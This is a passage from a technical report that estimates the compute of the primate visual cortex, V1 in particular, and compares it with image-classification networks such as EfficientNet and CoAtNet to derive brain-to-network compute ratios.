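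Kording makes a more basic objection. He says that simple models describe about 30% of the variance in V1, but you could describe half of the variance in your computer's transistors just by noticing that it is off at night. Some V1 neurons might stay silent until a certain feature appears and then carry out a complicated analysis that researchers would mistake for edge detection.

### Larger networks are not closer copies

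Linsley and colleagues found that the match between networks and IT worsens above about 70% ImageNet accuracy. This counts against the idea that resemblance to the cortex grows with a network's size or accuracy, which would make the largest classifiers the best ones to use in the functional method. They also looked for features of the more accurate networks that explained why some matched IT better than others. The number of weights or layers, the type of network and the variety of its training data made no difference.

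Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, ran a more controlled test. They trained more than 600 networks themselves, so that they could vary the size of the network and the amount of data separately. They compared the networks with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and also with the mistakes that primates make when they recognise objects. Their scores are correlations, divided by the highest value a model could reach, so they are not percentages of variance. With c for the training compute in units of 10¹³ FLOP, the scores followed these curves:

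neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 ÷ c^0.16

behaviour score = 1 − 1.4 ÷ c^0.06

Raising the training compute from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP moves the neural score from 0.42 to 0.45, close to its ceiling of 0.48. The behaviour score rises from 0.39 to 0.54 and in principle continues towards 1, but so slowly that reaching 0.9 would take about 10³² FLOP, ten trillion times the compute used to train ResNet-152. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

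In both studies, networks eventually stop matching the cortex more closely as they get better at classification, though the studies differ on whether the match then falls or levels off. So there is no reason to think that CoAtNet-7's FLOP count reflects the cortex's workload better than EfficientNet-B2's. The EfficientNets that Gokce and Schrimpf trained, B0 to B2, reached much the same neural scores as larger designs with less training compute.

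They also found that ResNets and EfficientNets scored quite well before training, with random weights. An untrained network recognises nothing, so part of the resemblance must come from the network's layout and the fitting procedure. Training improved the match most in IT and least in V1, which again suggests that a good match with V1 is weak evidence of object recognition.

Linsley and colleagues improved the match between networks and IT by training the networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people mark as informative. This training should not add to the inference compute.

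### How small a model of V1 can be

These experiments also give some idea of how much computation V1's responses require. The three-layer network that Cadena and colleagues trained on their recordings has about 24,000 weights that all the neurons share, and takes 40-by-40-pixel patches as input. Even if it used every weight at every pixel, it would need 38 million MAC per patch. The first five layers of VGG-19 need about 180 million for a patch the same size, and they predict V1 less than two percentage points better.

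Explaining the other half of the variance may not require a much larger model. The three-layer network did markedly worse with less data, so its score may partly reflect a shortage of recordings. For *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Fengtong Du and colleagues had far more data, from over 29,000 neurons in mouse V1 and up to 65,000 presentations of natural images. They predicted more than 70% of the variance with only two convolutional layers, the first fairly small. They could then shrink the second layer too by fitting a separate small model to each neuron. Similar simplifications worked for monkey V1.

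So at least in V1, better predictions haven't required bigger networks. But small models leave out a good deal. Cadena and colleagues' models predict one spike count for a 60-millisecond window and ignore the timing of spikes within it. They also predict only the part of the activity that depends on the picture, which averaged about 28% of the variance in the neurons the study kept. Storrs thinks the compute for the functionally necessary part of V1's work can be estimated to within a couple of orders of magnitude, though she adds that it can be hard to tell which processes are necessary.

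### What else the visual cortex does

Storrs calls naming the main object in a picture "a tiny portion" of what the visual system can do. People see a three-dimensional space they can move through, full of objects with materials, orientations and uses. She guesses that the brain recognises objects only after it has built a description of this kind. Kording gives the example of a water bottle. You want to know what it is, and also whether you can grasp it and hold it in a certain place.

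V1 also represents things that are not in the image. Won Mok Shim, the vision scientist who gave Carlsmith the figure of ten images a second, describes several examples in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Won Mok Shim, August 7, 2019* (2019). When an object appears in two positions in quick succession and people see it as moving, V1 fills in the positions in between. When perspective makes one of two equal shapes look larger, activity in V1 reflects its apparent size, not its size on the retina. A network that only passes signals forward, as most convolutional networks do, does nothing comparable.

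The anatomy suggests the same. V1 sends more connections back to the lateral geniculate nucleus than it receives from there, and V1 also receives many connections from V2 and other areas. One theory is that later areas send predictions down to V1, which passes up only the difference between the prediction and the input from the eyes. Shim says this has some experimental support, but the evidence isn't clear.

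In mice, the same V1 neurons respond to both pictures and the animal's own movements. In another experiment, mice ran down a virtual corridor with identical landmarks in two places, and V1 responded differently to the landmarks depending on where the mouse thought it was. These effects may not be as strong in people, but they make it hard to treat V1 as a simple edge detector.

The visual cortex also keeps learning, while a trained classifier's weights stay fixed. Kording thinks learning in the brain takes about as much compute as processing. If so, a comparison with inference compute should leave out about half of the cortex's total compute for this reason alone.

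### Why no measurement fixes the task share

No part of the visual cortex is devoted solely to recognising objects, so we can't isolate the task by counting the neurons in one region. Carlsmith suggests instead using the percentage of spikes, or of the energy spent on signalling, that the task causes. Drexler similarly wrote of the neural activity potentially available for a task.

Even this is hard to apply. The monkeys in Cadena and colleagues' experiment only had to look at a fixed point, but V1 still responded to the photographs, so not all the spikes that a picture causes come from recognising it. The same neurons can also carry several signals at once, as in the mice, and there is no obvious way to divide one spike between seeing and moving.

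Carlsmith made one loose attempt to calculate a share for V1 from the monkey recordings. In about half of the neurons, the picture accounted for some 28% of the variance, and networks trained on object recognition could predict about half of that:

0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 7%

He treats this as a possible minimum for V1 and says it may be much higher in other areas. But the same calculation gives 6.4% for the bank of edge filters, which can't recognise objects. The 7% therefore mostly measures how much of V1's activity depends on local features of the picture. Variance is also a poor measure of computation. Some of the unexplained variance may be noise that serves no task, in which case 7% is too low.

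A deeper difficulty is that visual tasks share much of their work. Suppose an area uses 60% of its computation on edges and surfaces that every task needs, 10% on naming objects and 30% on motion and depth. It would need 10% less computation if it stopped naming objects, but it would still need 70% if naming objects were its only task. Either figure could reasonably be called the share of the area's work that goes into recognising objects, and no experiment could settle the choice between them. Carlsmith mentions a version of the first measure, which asks how many fewer neurons a region would need if evolution could rebuild it without a given task, and he considers such questions hard to answer.

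### The arguments for a low and a high share

The argument for a low share is that the visual cortex does other work besides recognizing images. Between 20% and 30% of V1 neurons don't appear to respond to visual input, according to Storrs. Each of the others responds to one small patch of the scene, so neurons covering the edge of the visual field contribute little to naming an object in the centre. Shim adds that the visual system extracts different information from the same image depending on the person's task, such as finding an object or reading a stranger's gestures. Values of about 1%, like Carlsmith's middle estimate, reflect this view.

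A high share is easier to defend if most of those activities depend on the same underlying processing. Cadena and colleagues note that engineers have found the features learned by object classifiers extremely useful for many other visual tasks. Much of a classifier's compute therefore also goes to features that aren't specific to naming objects, and its FLOP count includes all of that compute. For a fair comparison, the brain estimate should include the shared work too, which means using the larger figure, 70% in the example above. By this reasoning, 1% is too low a share for the ventral stream unless nearly everything it does is useless for recognising objects.

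Storrs's description of vision could support either a high or a low task share. If people recognise objects only after building a three-dimensional model of the scene, the compute used to build it belongs in the brain's total, and the task share is high. But a classifier labels an image without such a model, and she thinks this is why networks trained only to name things are so fragile. Someone who counts the brain's compute for modelling the whole scene should then require the network to pass tests of scene understanding. Storrs also warns against overrating human vision, since people don't see sharply or in colour at the edge of the visual field, and the brain may take shortcuts too.

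Kording's objection applies to any share, high or low. He says the idea that each brain area does one simple job is dying out, and that researchers who look for a signal that matters to an animal find it all over the brain. In the primary motor cortex, which is supposed to be the movement area, rewards explain more of the variance than movement does. He accepts some specialisation, since sound explains more of the activity in the auditory cortex than in the visual cortex. But he thinks the only way to find out what vision requires is to build a system that learns all of it.

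Kording still offers a rough version of the comparison, in which vision takes up half of the brain and computers already do much of what vision does with very modest compute. Comparing all of vision with a collection of programs that together do most of it would avoid dividing up the cortex. The programs' total compute would then have to include motion, depth and other visual tasks, which a count for an ImageNet classifier leaves out.

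## Converting visual cortex into operations per second

An efficiency benchmark requires an estimate of the brain's compute that doesn't depend on vision networks, such as Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. V1's share of that total depends on whether we divide it by neuron count, volume or synapse count.

### How many signals arrive at synapses

The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, and most published totals fall between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. When a neuron fires, it sends a spike, a brief electrical pulse, to all the synapses where it contacts other neurons. The number of spikes reaching synapses each second is therefore the number of synapses multiplied by the average firing rate.

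The average firing rate is hard to measure. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates of the brain's compute used an average near that. But electrodes may pick up active neurons more often than quiet ones, and by one estimate, more than 90% of neurons in the primary visual cortex of cats are nearly silent. If a tenth of the neurons fired five times a second and the rest hardly ever fired, an experimenter who recorded only the active ones would overestimate the average about tenfold.

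The brain's energy supply also limits the firing rate, because every spike uses energy. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Assumptions that all lowered the estimated energy per spike raised this to only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith gives these calculations the most weight and uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, although the experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10. With his range, the result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spike arrivals per second.

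### How many FLOP to allow for each spike

The lowest allowance is one FLOP for each spike arriving at a synapse. The spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a program can represent this with a single addition. It doesn't need to multiply, as an artificial network does, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for the addition, since most estimates of the information stored in a synapse's strength are a few bits.

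The highest allowance is 100 FLOP per spike. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer, budgeted 40, and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggests a likely reason in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*. A spike's effect on the receiving cell rises and fades over milliseconds, so the effects of two spikes that arrive close together add up, and a model that ignores the shape of the response will get the sum wrong. The remaining 60 FLOP allow for details that nobody has yet shown to matter.

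Multiplying the arrivals by 1 to 100 FLOP gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but this covers only the synapses. A program also has to compute whether each neuron fires, and it may have to do so many times a second even if the neuron rarely fires. Applying a very simple rule 100 times a second to 100 billion neurons takes 10¹³ FLOP/s. Using the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic description of the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks these equations include more detail than the brain's tasks require.

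Learning fits into the same range. Several experts he spoke to, including Kording, thought learning would about double the computation. He concluded that glia (non-neuronal cells, which make up about half of the brain's total) and several rarer kinds of signal were unlikely to add much, mainly because neuroscientists treat them as secondary and because neurons use most of the brain's energy.

These ranges agree so well partly because Carlsmith didn't derive them independently. He started from one FLOP per spike and then checked that a hundredfold margin would cover the complications he knew of.

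### Counting time steps instead of spikes

The calculation counts no operations for a synapse while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, typically once a millisecond. At that rate, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, so even at one FLOP per update, the low end of the estimate is at the top of the range above. The difference arises entirely because each synapse receives a spike at most about once in a thousand steps.

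A program can skip updating a synapse between spikes if nothing there changes. A large 2009 simulation of the cortex did this, updating each neuron at every time step but each synapse only when a spike arrived. The higher count, which includes every synapse at every step, would be justified if something that matters for the task changed continuously at synapses, such as the chemistry that controls how they learn.

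The same choice affects the network's count. A network's usual FLOP count includes multiplications by zero, which are the equivalent of idle synapses. Carlsmith cites a claim by the chip maker Cerebras that 50% to 98% of the multiplications in deep learning are by zero. If so, skipping them would reduce a network's count by a factor of between 2 and 50. Comparing a spike-based figure for the cortex with a full count for the network therefore makes the brain look more efficient than a like-for-like comparison would.

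### From the whole brain to V1

The simplest way to estimate V1's compute is to multiply an estimate for the whole brain by V1's share of the brain's neurons. The 1995 count of 280 million neurons in V1 is about 0.3% of the total, which gives 3 × 10¹⁰ to 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Scaling up the chimpanzee counts instead gives a share of up to 3%, and therefore up to ten times as much compute.

But a cortical area's share of the brain's neurons is a poor measure of its share of the brain's computation, because about 80% of those neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure that helps coordinate movement. Most cerebellar neurons are tiny granule cells with few synapses each, and the cerebellum takes up only about 10% of the brain's volume and uses less than 10% of its energy. In an estimate that counts signals at synapses, a granule cell should count for much less than a cortical neuron, so weighting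 all neurons equally underestimates V1's share.

Using V1's share of cortical neurons would avoid the cerebellum, but V1's neurons are packed unusually densely, so each probably has fewer synapses than neurons elsewhere in the cortex. Volume is less sensitive to both problems. V1 is a little under 1% of the brain by volume, which gives about 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

A third method starts from V1's own synapses. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a reconstruction of about one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing roughly half a billion synapses. At that density, the 11 cubic centimetres of human V1 would have about 5 × 10¹² synapses. If each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second and each spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP, V1 would need 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

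| Basis for V1 | Quantity | FLOP/s for V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the brain's neurons, 1995 count | 0.3% | 3 × 10¹⁰ to 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Share of the brain's neurons, scaled up from chimpanzees | up to 3% | 3 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Share of the brain's volume | about 1% | 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ |
| Synapse density in mouse visual cortex | 5 × 10¹² synapses | 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁴ |

The last range is narrower only because it uses a single synapse count. Mouse and human cortex may well differ in density, perhaps severalfold, so both ends of the range are less certain than they look. The range also assumes that V1's neurons fire at the average rate for the whole cortex. If they averaged ten spikes a second, the top of the range would be 5 × 10¹⁵.

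The mouse density also gives a rough check on the neuron counts. If 280 million neurons shared 5 × 10¹² synapses, each would have about 18,000, which is above the usual range of 1,000 to 10,000. A count of 1.4 to 2.9 billion neurons gives 1,700 to 3,600 synapses each, which is within that range. This mildly supports Carlsmith's suspicion that the 1995 count is too low.

Three of the four ranges are centred on 10¹³ FLOP/s or slightly more, and the fourth relies on the doubtful neuron count. Carlsmith's neuron figures for the whole visual cortex are about 3.5 times those for V1. Since neurons outside V1 have more room for synapses, the compute for the whole visual cortex could be up to ten times V1's, or about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

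### A model neuron that took seven layers to imitate

All these figures assume that a neuron does something fairly simple with its input. The most striking evidence against that comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained artificial networks to imitate one neuron from the cortex. The neuron was a detailed simulation rather than a living cell, so they could feed it any pattern of spikes and record its exact response. The simulation included the whole dendritic tree, the branching structure where the neuron receives most of its synapses.

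*Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) reports that a network with one hidden layer was enough to fit a neuron well when its synapses had only the fastest type of excitatory receptor. A good fit took five to eight hidden layers after NMDA receptors were added, which stay open for longer and let current in only when the surrounding dendrite is already active.

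The seven-layer version had 128 units in each layer. It predicted 94.6% of the variance in the simulated neuron's voltage and predicted its individual spikes to the millisecond. Carlsmith calculated that the first layer, in which 128 units each take input from 1,278 synapses over 35 milliseconds, needs 5.7 million MAC, and the other six layers need 3.4 million. The network does this 1,000 times a second, so simulating one neuron takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, as much as EfficientNet-B2 uses to classify ten photographs a second.

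If every neuron needed such a network, the brain would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s and V1 at least 5 × 10¹⁸, thousands of times the highest figure in the table above.

### Whether one neuron really needs that much

Beniaguev and colleagues called their network's size an upper bound on the size needed, thought that a much smaller network might exist, and released their data so that others could look for one. Some of the computation is also easy to avoid. If each synapse receives one spike a second, about 99.9% of the first layer's inputs are zero, and skipping them would reduce the total from 9 million MAC per millisecond to about 3.4 million.

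Dario Amodei, then advising Open Philanthropy, gave a more general reason to expect a smaller number. Much of what dendrites do seems to be adding up the inputs on one branch and applying a nonlinear rule, such as passing the sum on only if it exceeds a threshold. Because the branches form a tree, there can't be more of these steps than inputs.

Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. Without branches, it needs 1,000 additions and one nonlinear step, for which he allows 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. Dividing the inputs evenly among ten branches raises the total to 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total would be only about 11 times higher. But in the seven-layer network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, which isn't possible in a tree.

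The tree argument is weaker against a compute budget based on counting spikes. At one spike per synapse per second, a neuron with 1,000 synapses receives an average of one spike per millisecond, so the least demanding model uses one FLOP per millisecond. If a program also had to evaluate a hundred branches every millisecond, it would need another 1,100 FLOP each time, which increases the total more than a thousandfold. That is still only 1.1 million FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. The argument is therefore compatible with the top of Carlsmith's range but doesn't support the bottom. Several experts he consulted found the argument persuasive, and one did not.

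*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) reports a model that matches the detailed simulation's spikes at the same millisecond resolution with a few thousand parameters, compared with millions for the earlier network. Each model neuron keeps a set of internal memories that fade at different speeds. At every time step, a small network with one hidden layer uses these memories and the new synaptic input to update the memories and produce the output.

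If the model has 5,000 weights and uses each once a millisecond, it needs 10⁷ FLOP/s, or 1/2,000 of what the seven-layer network needs. This is only a rough conversion. The table compares this model with the other neuron models, using the 1995 count for V1. With the highest chimpanzee-based count, the values in the last column would be ten times higher.

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Whole brain | V1, 280 million neurons |
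|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold rule, 100 steps a second | 100 | 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 1.3 × 10⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹² |
| 100 dendritic branches, 1,000 steps a second | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, 5,000 weights | 10⁷ | 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Seven-layer network | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ | 6 × 10¹⁸ |

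Replacing the seven-layer network with the smaller model lowers the estimate of the brain's compute from 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range to about ten times.

Human neurons may take more compute to imitate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* applies the same test to detailed models of cells from the cortex's upper layers. At every depth the researchers tried, networks with 128 units per layer imitated the human cell less accurately than the rat cell. They attribute this to the human neurons' larger dendritic trees and to a sharper response in their NMDA receptors. The test doesn't measure how much more compute a good imitation of the human cell would take.

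All three studies imitate simulated neurons, and nobody knows how closely the simulations match real ones. Real neurons may also never receive the input patterns that produce the most complicated behaviour. Older and simpler models did fairly well on similar tests. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues predicted 94% of the variance in a detailed model neuron's output with a two-layer network, and 82% with a one-layer network.

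Predicting a neuron's behaviour may also take more computation than performing its function. Carlsmith points out that it may take a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing whether the neuron's complexity is useful by teaching a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was very sceptical that this could work.

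Even if neurons are as complex as the simulations suggest, a program might do the same task with more units that are simpler. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses networks of Expressive Leaky Memory neurons, in which researchers can vary the number of neurons and the complexity of each separately. Such experiments could show how many simple units are needed to replace a complex one. That number matters more for the comparison with vision networks than the compute needed to copy a neuron exactly.

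### Why counting parts can overstate the computation

Carlsmith tested the logic of his method on a computer chip, Nvidia's V100. An engineer who knew nothing about how the chip works might count its 20 billion transistors, note that its clock ticks about a billion times a second, and assume one FLOP per transistor per tick, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The estimate is 200,000 times too high because a single multiplication takes many transistors.

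If synapses are more like transistors than like multiplications, his range for the brain is also too high, but the factor of 200,000 can't be applied directly to the brain. Dividing the range by it would give the whole brain between 5 × 10⁷ and 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and much of that range is below what EfficientNet-B2 needs to recognize objects in photographs. The chip estimate also counts every transistor at every clock tick, whether or not it switches, so it resembles the time-step count more than the spike count. Counting parts can also give too low a figure, if the model leaves out something essential.

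The redundancy that Meister described, with many noisy neurons representing one quantity, is another reason to expect a lower figure. Recordings give this some support, since activity in local networks of thousands of neurons seems to follow only about ten independent patterns. Carlsmith says he would have investigated this next if he had had more time. The reduction could be large, but computing a few variables can still take many operations. A vision network, for example, uses billions of operations to produce a single label.

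Barak Pearlmutter, a neuroscientist and computer scientist, adds two more reasons in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*. Computers can use tricks the brain can't use, and the brain may spend some of its resources on maintenance that a computer doesn't need.

On balance, Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures stronger than those for higher ones. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the whole brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. Allotting V1 one per cent of 10¹⁵ gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, the same as the middle of the range by volume.

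Networks that predict V1's responses to pictures offer a rough check, because they don't model individual synapses. The MICrONS project recorded tens of thousands of neurons while a mouse watched films, then reconstructed the same tissue, and researchers have trained networks on these recordings. Like the retina networks, these networks share most of their layers across neurons, and only the last step has separate weights for each neuron.

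The models of monkey V1 by Cadena and colleagues give an idea of how much compute this takes. Their three-layer network has about 24,000 shared weights. Applying all of them ten times a second at a million pixels, roughly one for each retinal ganglion cell, takes 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. The separate weights for each neuron can take far more. Their VGG-19 model fitted 25,600 per neuron, which would require 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 280 million neurons, but most of those weights are close to zero. If only 1% of them matter, the total for V1, including the shared weights, is about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

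These figures lie on either side of 10¹³, although the models are incomplete. The figures are also based on how much compute vision networks use, so including them in an efficiency benchmark would be circular.

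## Working out the ratio and testing its sensitivity

The estimate of roughly 10¹³ FLOP/s for V1 comes from synapses and spikes, so dividing it by a vision network's compute gives a ratio that isn't circular. In the main published comparisons with the visual cortex, Drexler, Carlsmith and Zarncke each start instead from a network's compute and end with an estimate for the whole brain. But they publish their inputs, so anyone with an independent figure for the brain can turn their comparisons into compute ratios.

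### Three published comparisons

Drexler asked whether a machine that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has more capacity than a human brain. Nvidia sold such a machine for $150,000 in 2017. By 2020, about ten V100 chips would have been enough to reach that speed, at roughly $10,000 each according to Open Philanthropy.

He compares two fractions:

- Google's Inception network, at ten images a second, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which is 10⁻⁵ of the machine's capacity.
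- The visual cortex makes up more than 10% of the brain, and Inception's task might take the equivalent of 1% of it, which is 10⁻³ of the brain.

The second fraction is 100 times the first, so on these figures the machine has 100 times the brain's capacity. Drexler thinks using volume is conservative, because the brain concentrates its activity in the areas a task needs.

Drexler's figure for the network is too low. It comes from *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the first Inception network, GoogLeNet, designed to use 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image. The operations the paper lists for the network's layers add up to 1.502 billion. Counting each multiply-add as two FLOP gives 3 × 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images per second, which lowers his ratio from 100 to 33.

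GoogLeNet's contest result also came from seven networks working together, so one network's compute understates what was used to reach that accuracy. Inception-v3, a later version, reaches 94.4% when allowed five guesses per image, close to the human annotator's 94.9%. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) lists its compute as 5.7 billion MAC per image. Using Inception-v3 lowers Drexler's ratio to about 9.

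The other fraction may also be too low, which would make the ratio too small. Elsewhere in the chapter, Drexler says the visual cortex occupies about 20% of the brain. He thinks it would be hard to defend a fraction below 0.001 or above 0.1 for the early visual processing that networks and the cortex have in common, so the 0.001 he uses is the bottom of his own range. At 0.1, his original calculation would give a ratio of 10,000 and put the whole brain at 10¹¹ FLOP/s, which is about what Inception-v3 uses to label ten photographs a second.

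Drexler's conclusion that such a machine probably equals or exceeds the brain is more robust than his figure of 100. With Inception-v3, the conclusion fails only if the network's task takes up less than about 0.01% of the brain, or a thousandth of the visual cortex. He also makes comparisons for speech recognition, translation and Moravec's retina, and gets ratios of 1,000, 100 and 10 respectively. The machine comes out ahead in all three, but he chose the brain fractions for speech and translation himself, to the nearest power of ten, so the agreement supports his conclusion only modestly.

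Carlsmith uses EfficientNet-B2 at ten images a second, which he puts at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and makes three estimates:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the region that does the task | 10% of the visual cortex | 1% of the visual cortex | 1% of V1 |
| Share of the whole brain | 0.1% to 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.03% |
| Allowance for the network's shortcomings | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
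| Whole brain, FLOP/s | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The high estimate refers to V1, and the other two refer to the whole visual cortex. Carlsmith takes the visual cortex to contain between 1% and 10% of the brain's neurons, so each of those two estimates spans a tenfold range.

The highest value is 30,000 times the lowest. The allowance contributes a factor of 100, the task share about 30, and the size of the visual cortex 10. Carlsmith pairs the largest share with the smallest allowance and the smallest share with the largest allowance, which makes the range as wide as his inputs permit. He concludes only that a brain figure well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s requires assuming both that the task uses about 1% of V1 and that it needs a thousand times the compute of EfficientNet-B2.

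Tan and Le count EfficientNet-B2's 1.0 billion operations in MACs, like ResNet-50's 4.1 billion, so all of Carlsmith's whole-brain figures should be twice as high.

Zarncke makes no allowance and uses no task share. He treats CoAtNet-7 as equivalent to the whole of V1 and scales up by the number of neurons:

2.6 × 10¹² FLOP × 10 images per second × (86 billion ÷ 280 million) = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

Most of those 86 billion neurons are the cerebellum's tiny granule cells, and using only the cortex's 16 billion neurons gives 1.5 × 10¹⁵. Strictly, that covers only the cortex, but the cerebellum would probably add little. The result also depends on which count of V1's neurons is right:

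| Scaling from V1 to the whole | Factor | Result, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons, 280 million in V1 | 307 | 8.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Power, 20 watts for the brain and 0.18 for V1 | 111 | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| Volume, V1 as 1% of the brain | 100 | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Cortical neurons, 280 million in V1 | 57 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| All neurons, 2.9 billion in V1 | 30 | 7.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Cortical neurons, 2.9 billion in V1 | 5.5 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |

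CoAtNet-7's operation count is very probably in MACs, which would double every result in the table. Zarncke worried more about resolution, since the eye has 120 million rods and the network's input has a quarter of a million pixels. Scaling the network up to match the rods would multiply his estimate by about 460. But the retina reduces the rods' signals to about a million nerve fibres before they reach V1, so the mismatch with the cortex's input is far smaller.

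The three comparisons look more alike once they share a figure for the brain. The next table uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, counts a MAC as two FLOP and leaves out Carlsmith's allowance:

| | Network, FLOP/s | Share of the brain | Whole-brain figure, as published or implied | Compute ratio with the brain at 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.1% | 10¹³ | 33 |
| Carlsmith, middle | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | 5 to 50 |
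| Zarncke | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 0.3% | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 0.06 |

Carlsmith and Zarncke assume shares of the brain that differ by a factor of 30 at most, while CoAtNet-7 uses about 2,600 times as much compute as EfficientNet-B2. Zarncke's estimate for the brain still falls within Carlsmith's middle range because Carlsmith's allowance of 100 offsets much of the difference between the two networks.

### A worked example

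The example uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain, the logarithmic midpoint of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. V1's share is 0.3% by the 1995 neuron count or about 1% by volume, which gives it between 3 × 10¹² and 10¹³ FLOP/s.

The simplest assumption about the task share is that all of V1's computation goes into recognising objects. This overestimates the compute used for recognition because V1 also does other work, but counting V1 alone underestimates it by leaving out the later visual areas. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel exactly.

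With the operation counts that Carlsmith and Zarncke used, EfficientNet-B2 needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second, which gives a compute ratio of 300 to 1,000. CoAtNet-7 needs 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which gives a ratio of 0.1 to 0.4. EfficientNet-B2 therefore looks hundreds of times more efficient than V1, and CoAtNet-7 several times less efficient, although the estimate for V1 is the same in both comparisons. Converting MACs to FLOP halves both ratios, so the contrast between the networks doesn't change.

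The table fills in some networks between the two, with counts from Tan and Le and from Dai and colleagues, all converted to FLOP:

| Network | Input (pixels) | Top-1 accuracy | FLOP/s at 10 images per second | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 224 × 224 | 77.1% | 7.8 × 10⁹ | 400 to 1,300 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 260 × 260 | 80.1% | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 150 to 500 |
| ResNet-50 | 224 × 224 | 76.0% | 8.2 × 10¹⁰ | 40 to 120 |
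| CoAtNet-2 | 224 × 224 | 87.1% | 3.1 × 10¹¹ | 10 to 30 |
| CoAtNet-3 | 384 × 384 | 88.5% | 2.3 × 10¹² | 1.3 to 4.4 |
| CoAtNet-4 | 512 × 512 | 89.1% | 7.2 × 10¹² | 0.4 to 1.4 |
| ViT-H/14 | 518 × 518 | 88.6% | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 0.15 to 0.5 |
| CoAtNet-7 | 512 × 512 | 90.9% | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 0.06 to 0.2 |

A network uses about as much compute as V1 at between 3 × 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP per image. Accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a network uses more or less than V1. CoAtNet-3 and ViT-H/14 have almost the same accuracy, but ViT-H/14 uses nine times as much compute, which puts it above V1 and CoAtNet-3 below.

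If we use the network that passes each human-level test with the least compute, the ratio is 150 to 500 for the old five-guess test (EfficientNet-B2), 10 to 30 for an ordinary trained labeller's score (probably CoAtNet-2), and 0.4 to 1.4 for the best labeller's score (EVA-02).

### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from EfficientNet-B2 at ten images a second, with V1 at 10¹³ FLOP/s and a task share of 100%, which gives a compute ratio of 500. Each row changes one input and keeps the others fixed.

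| Input | Range | Compute ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | EfficientNet-B2 to CoAtNet-7 | 500 to 0.2 | 3.4 |
| Human-level test | five guesses on ImageNet to new distortions | 500 to 1 | 2.7 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 to 100 | 50 to 5,000 | 2 |
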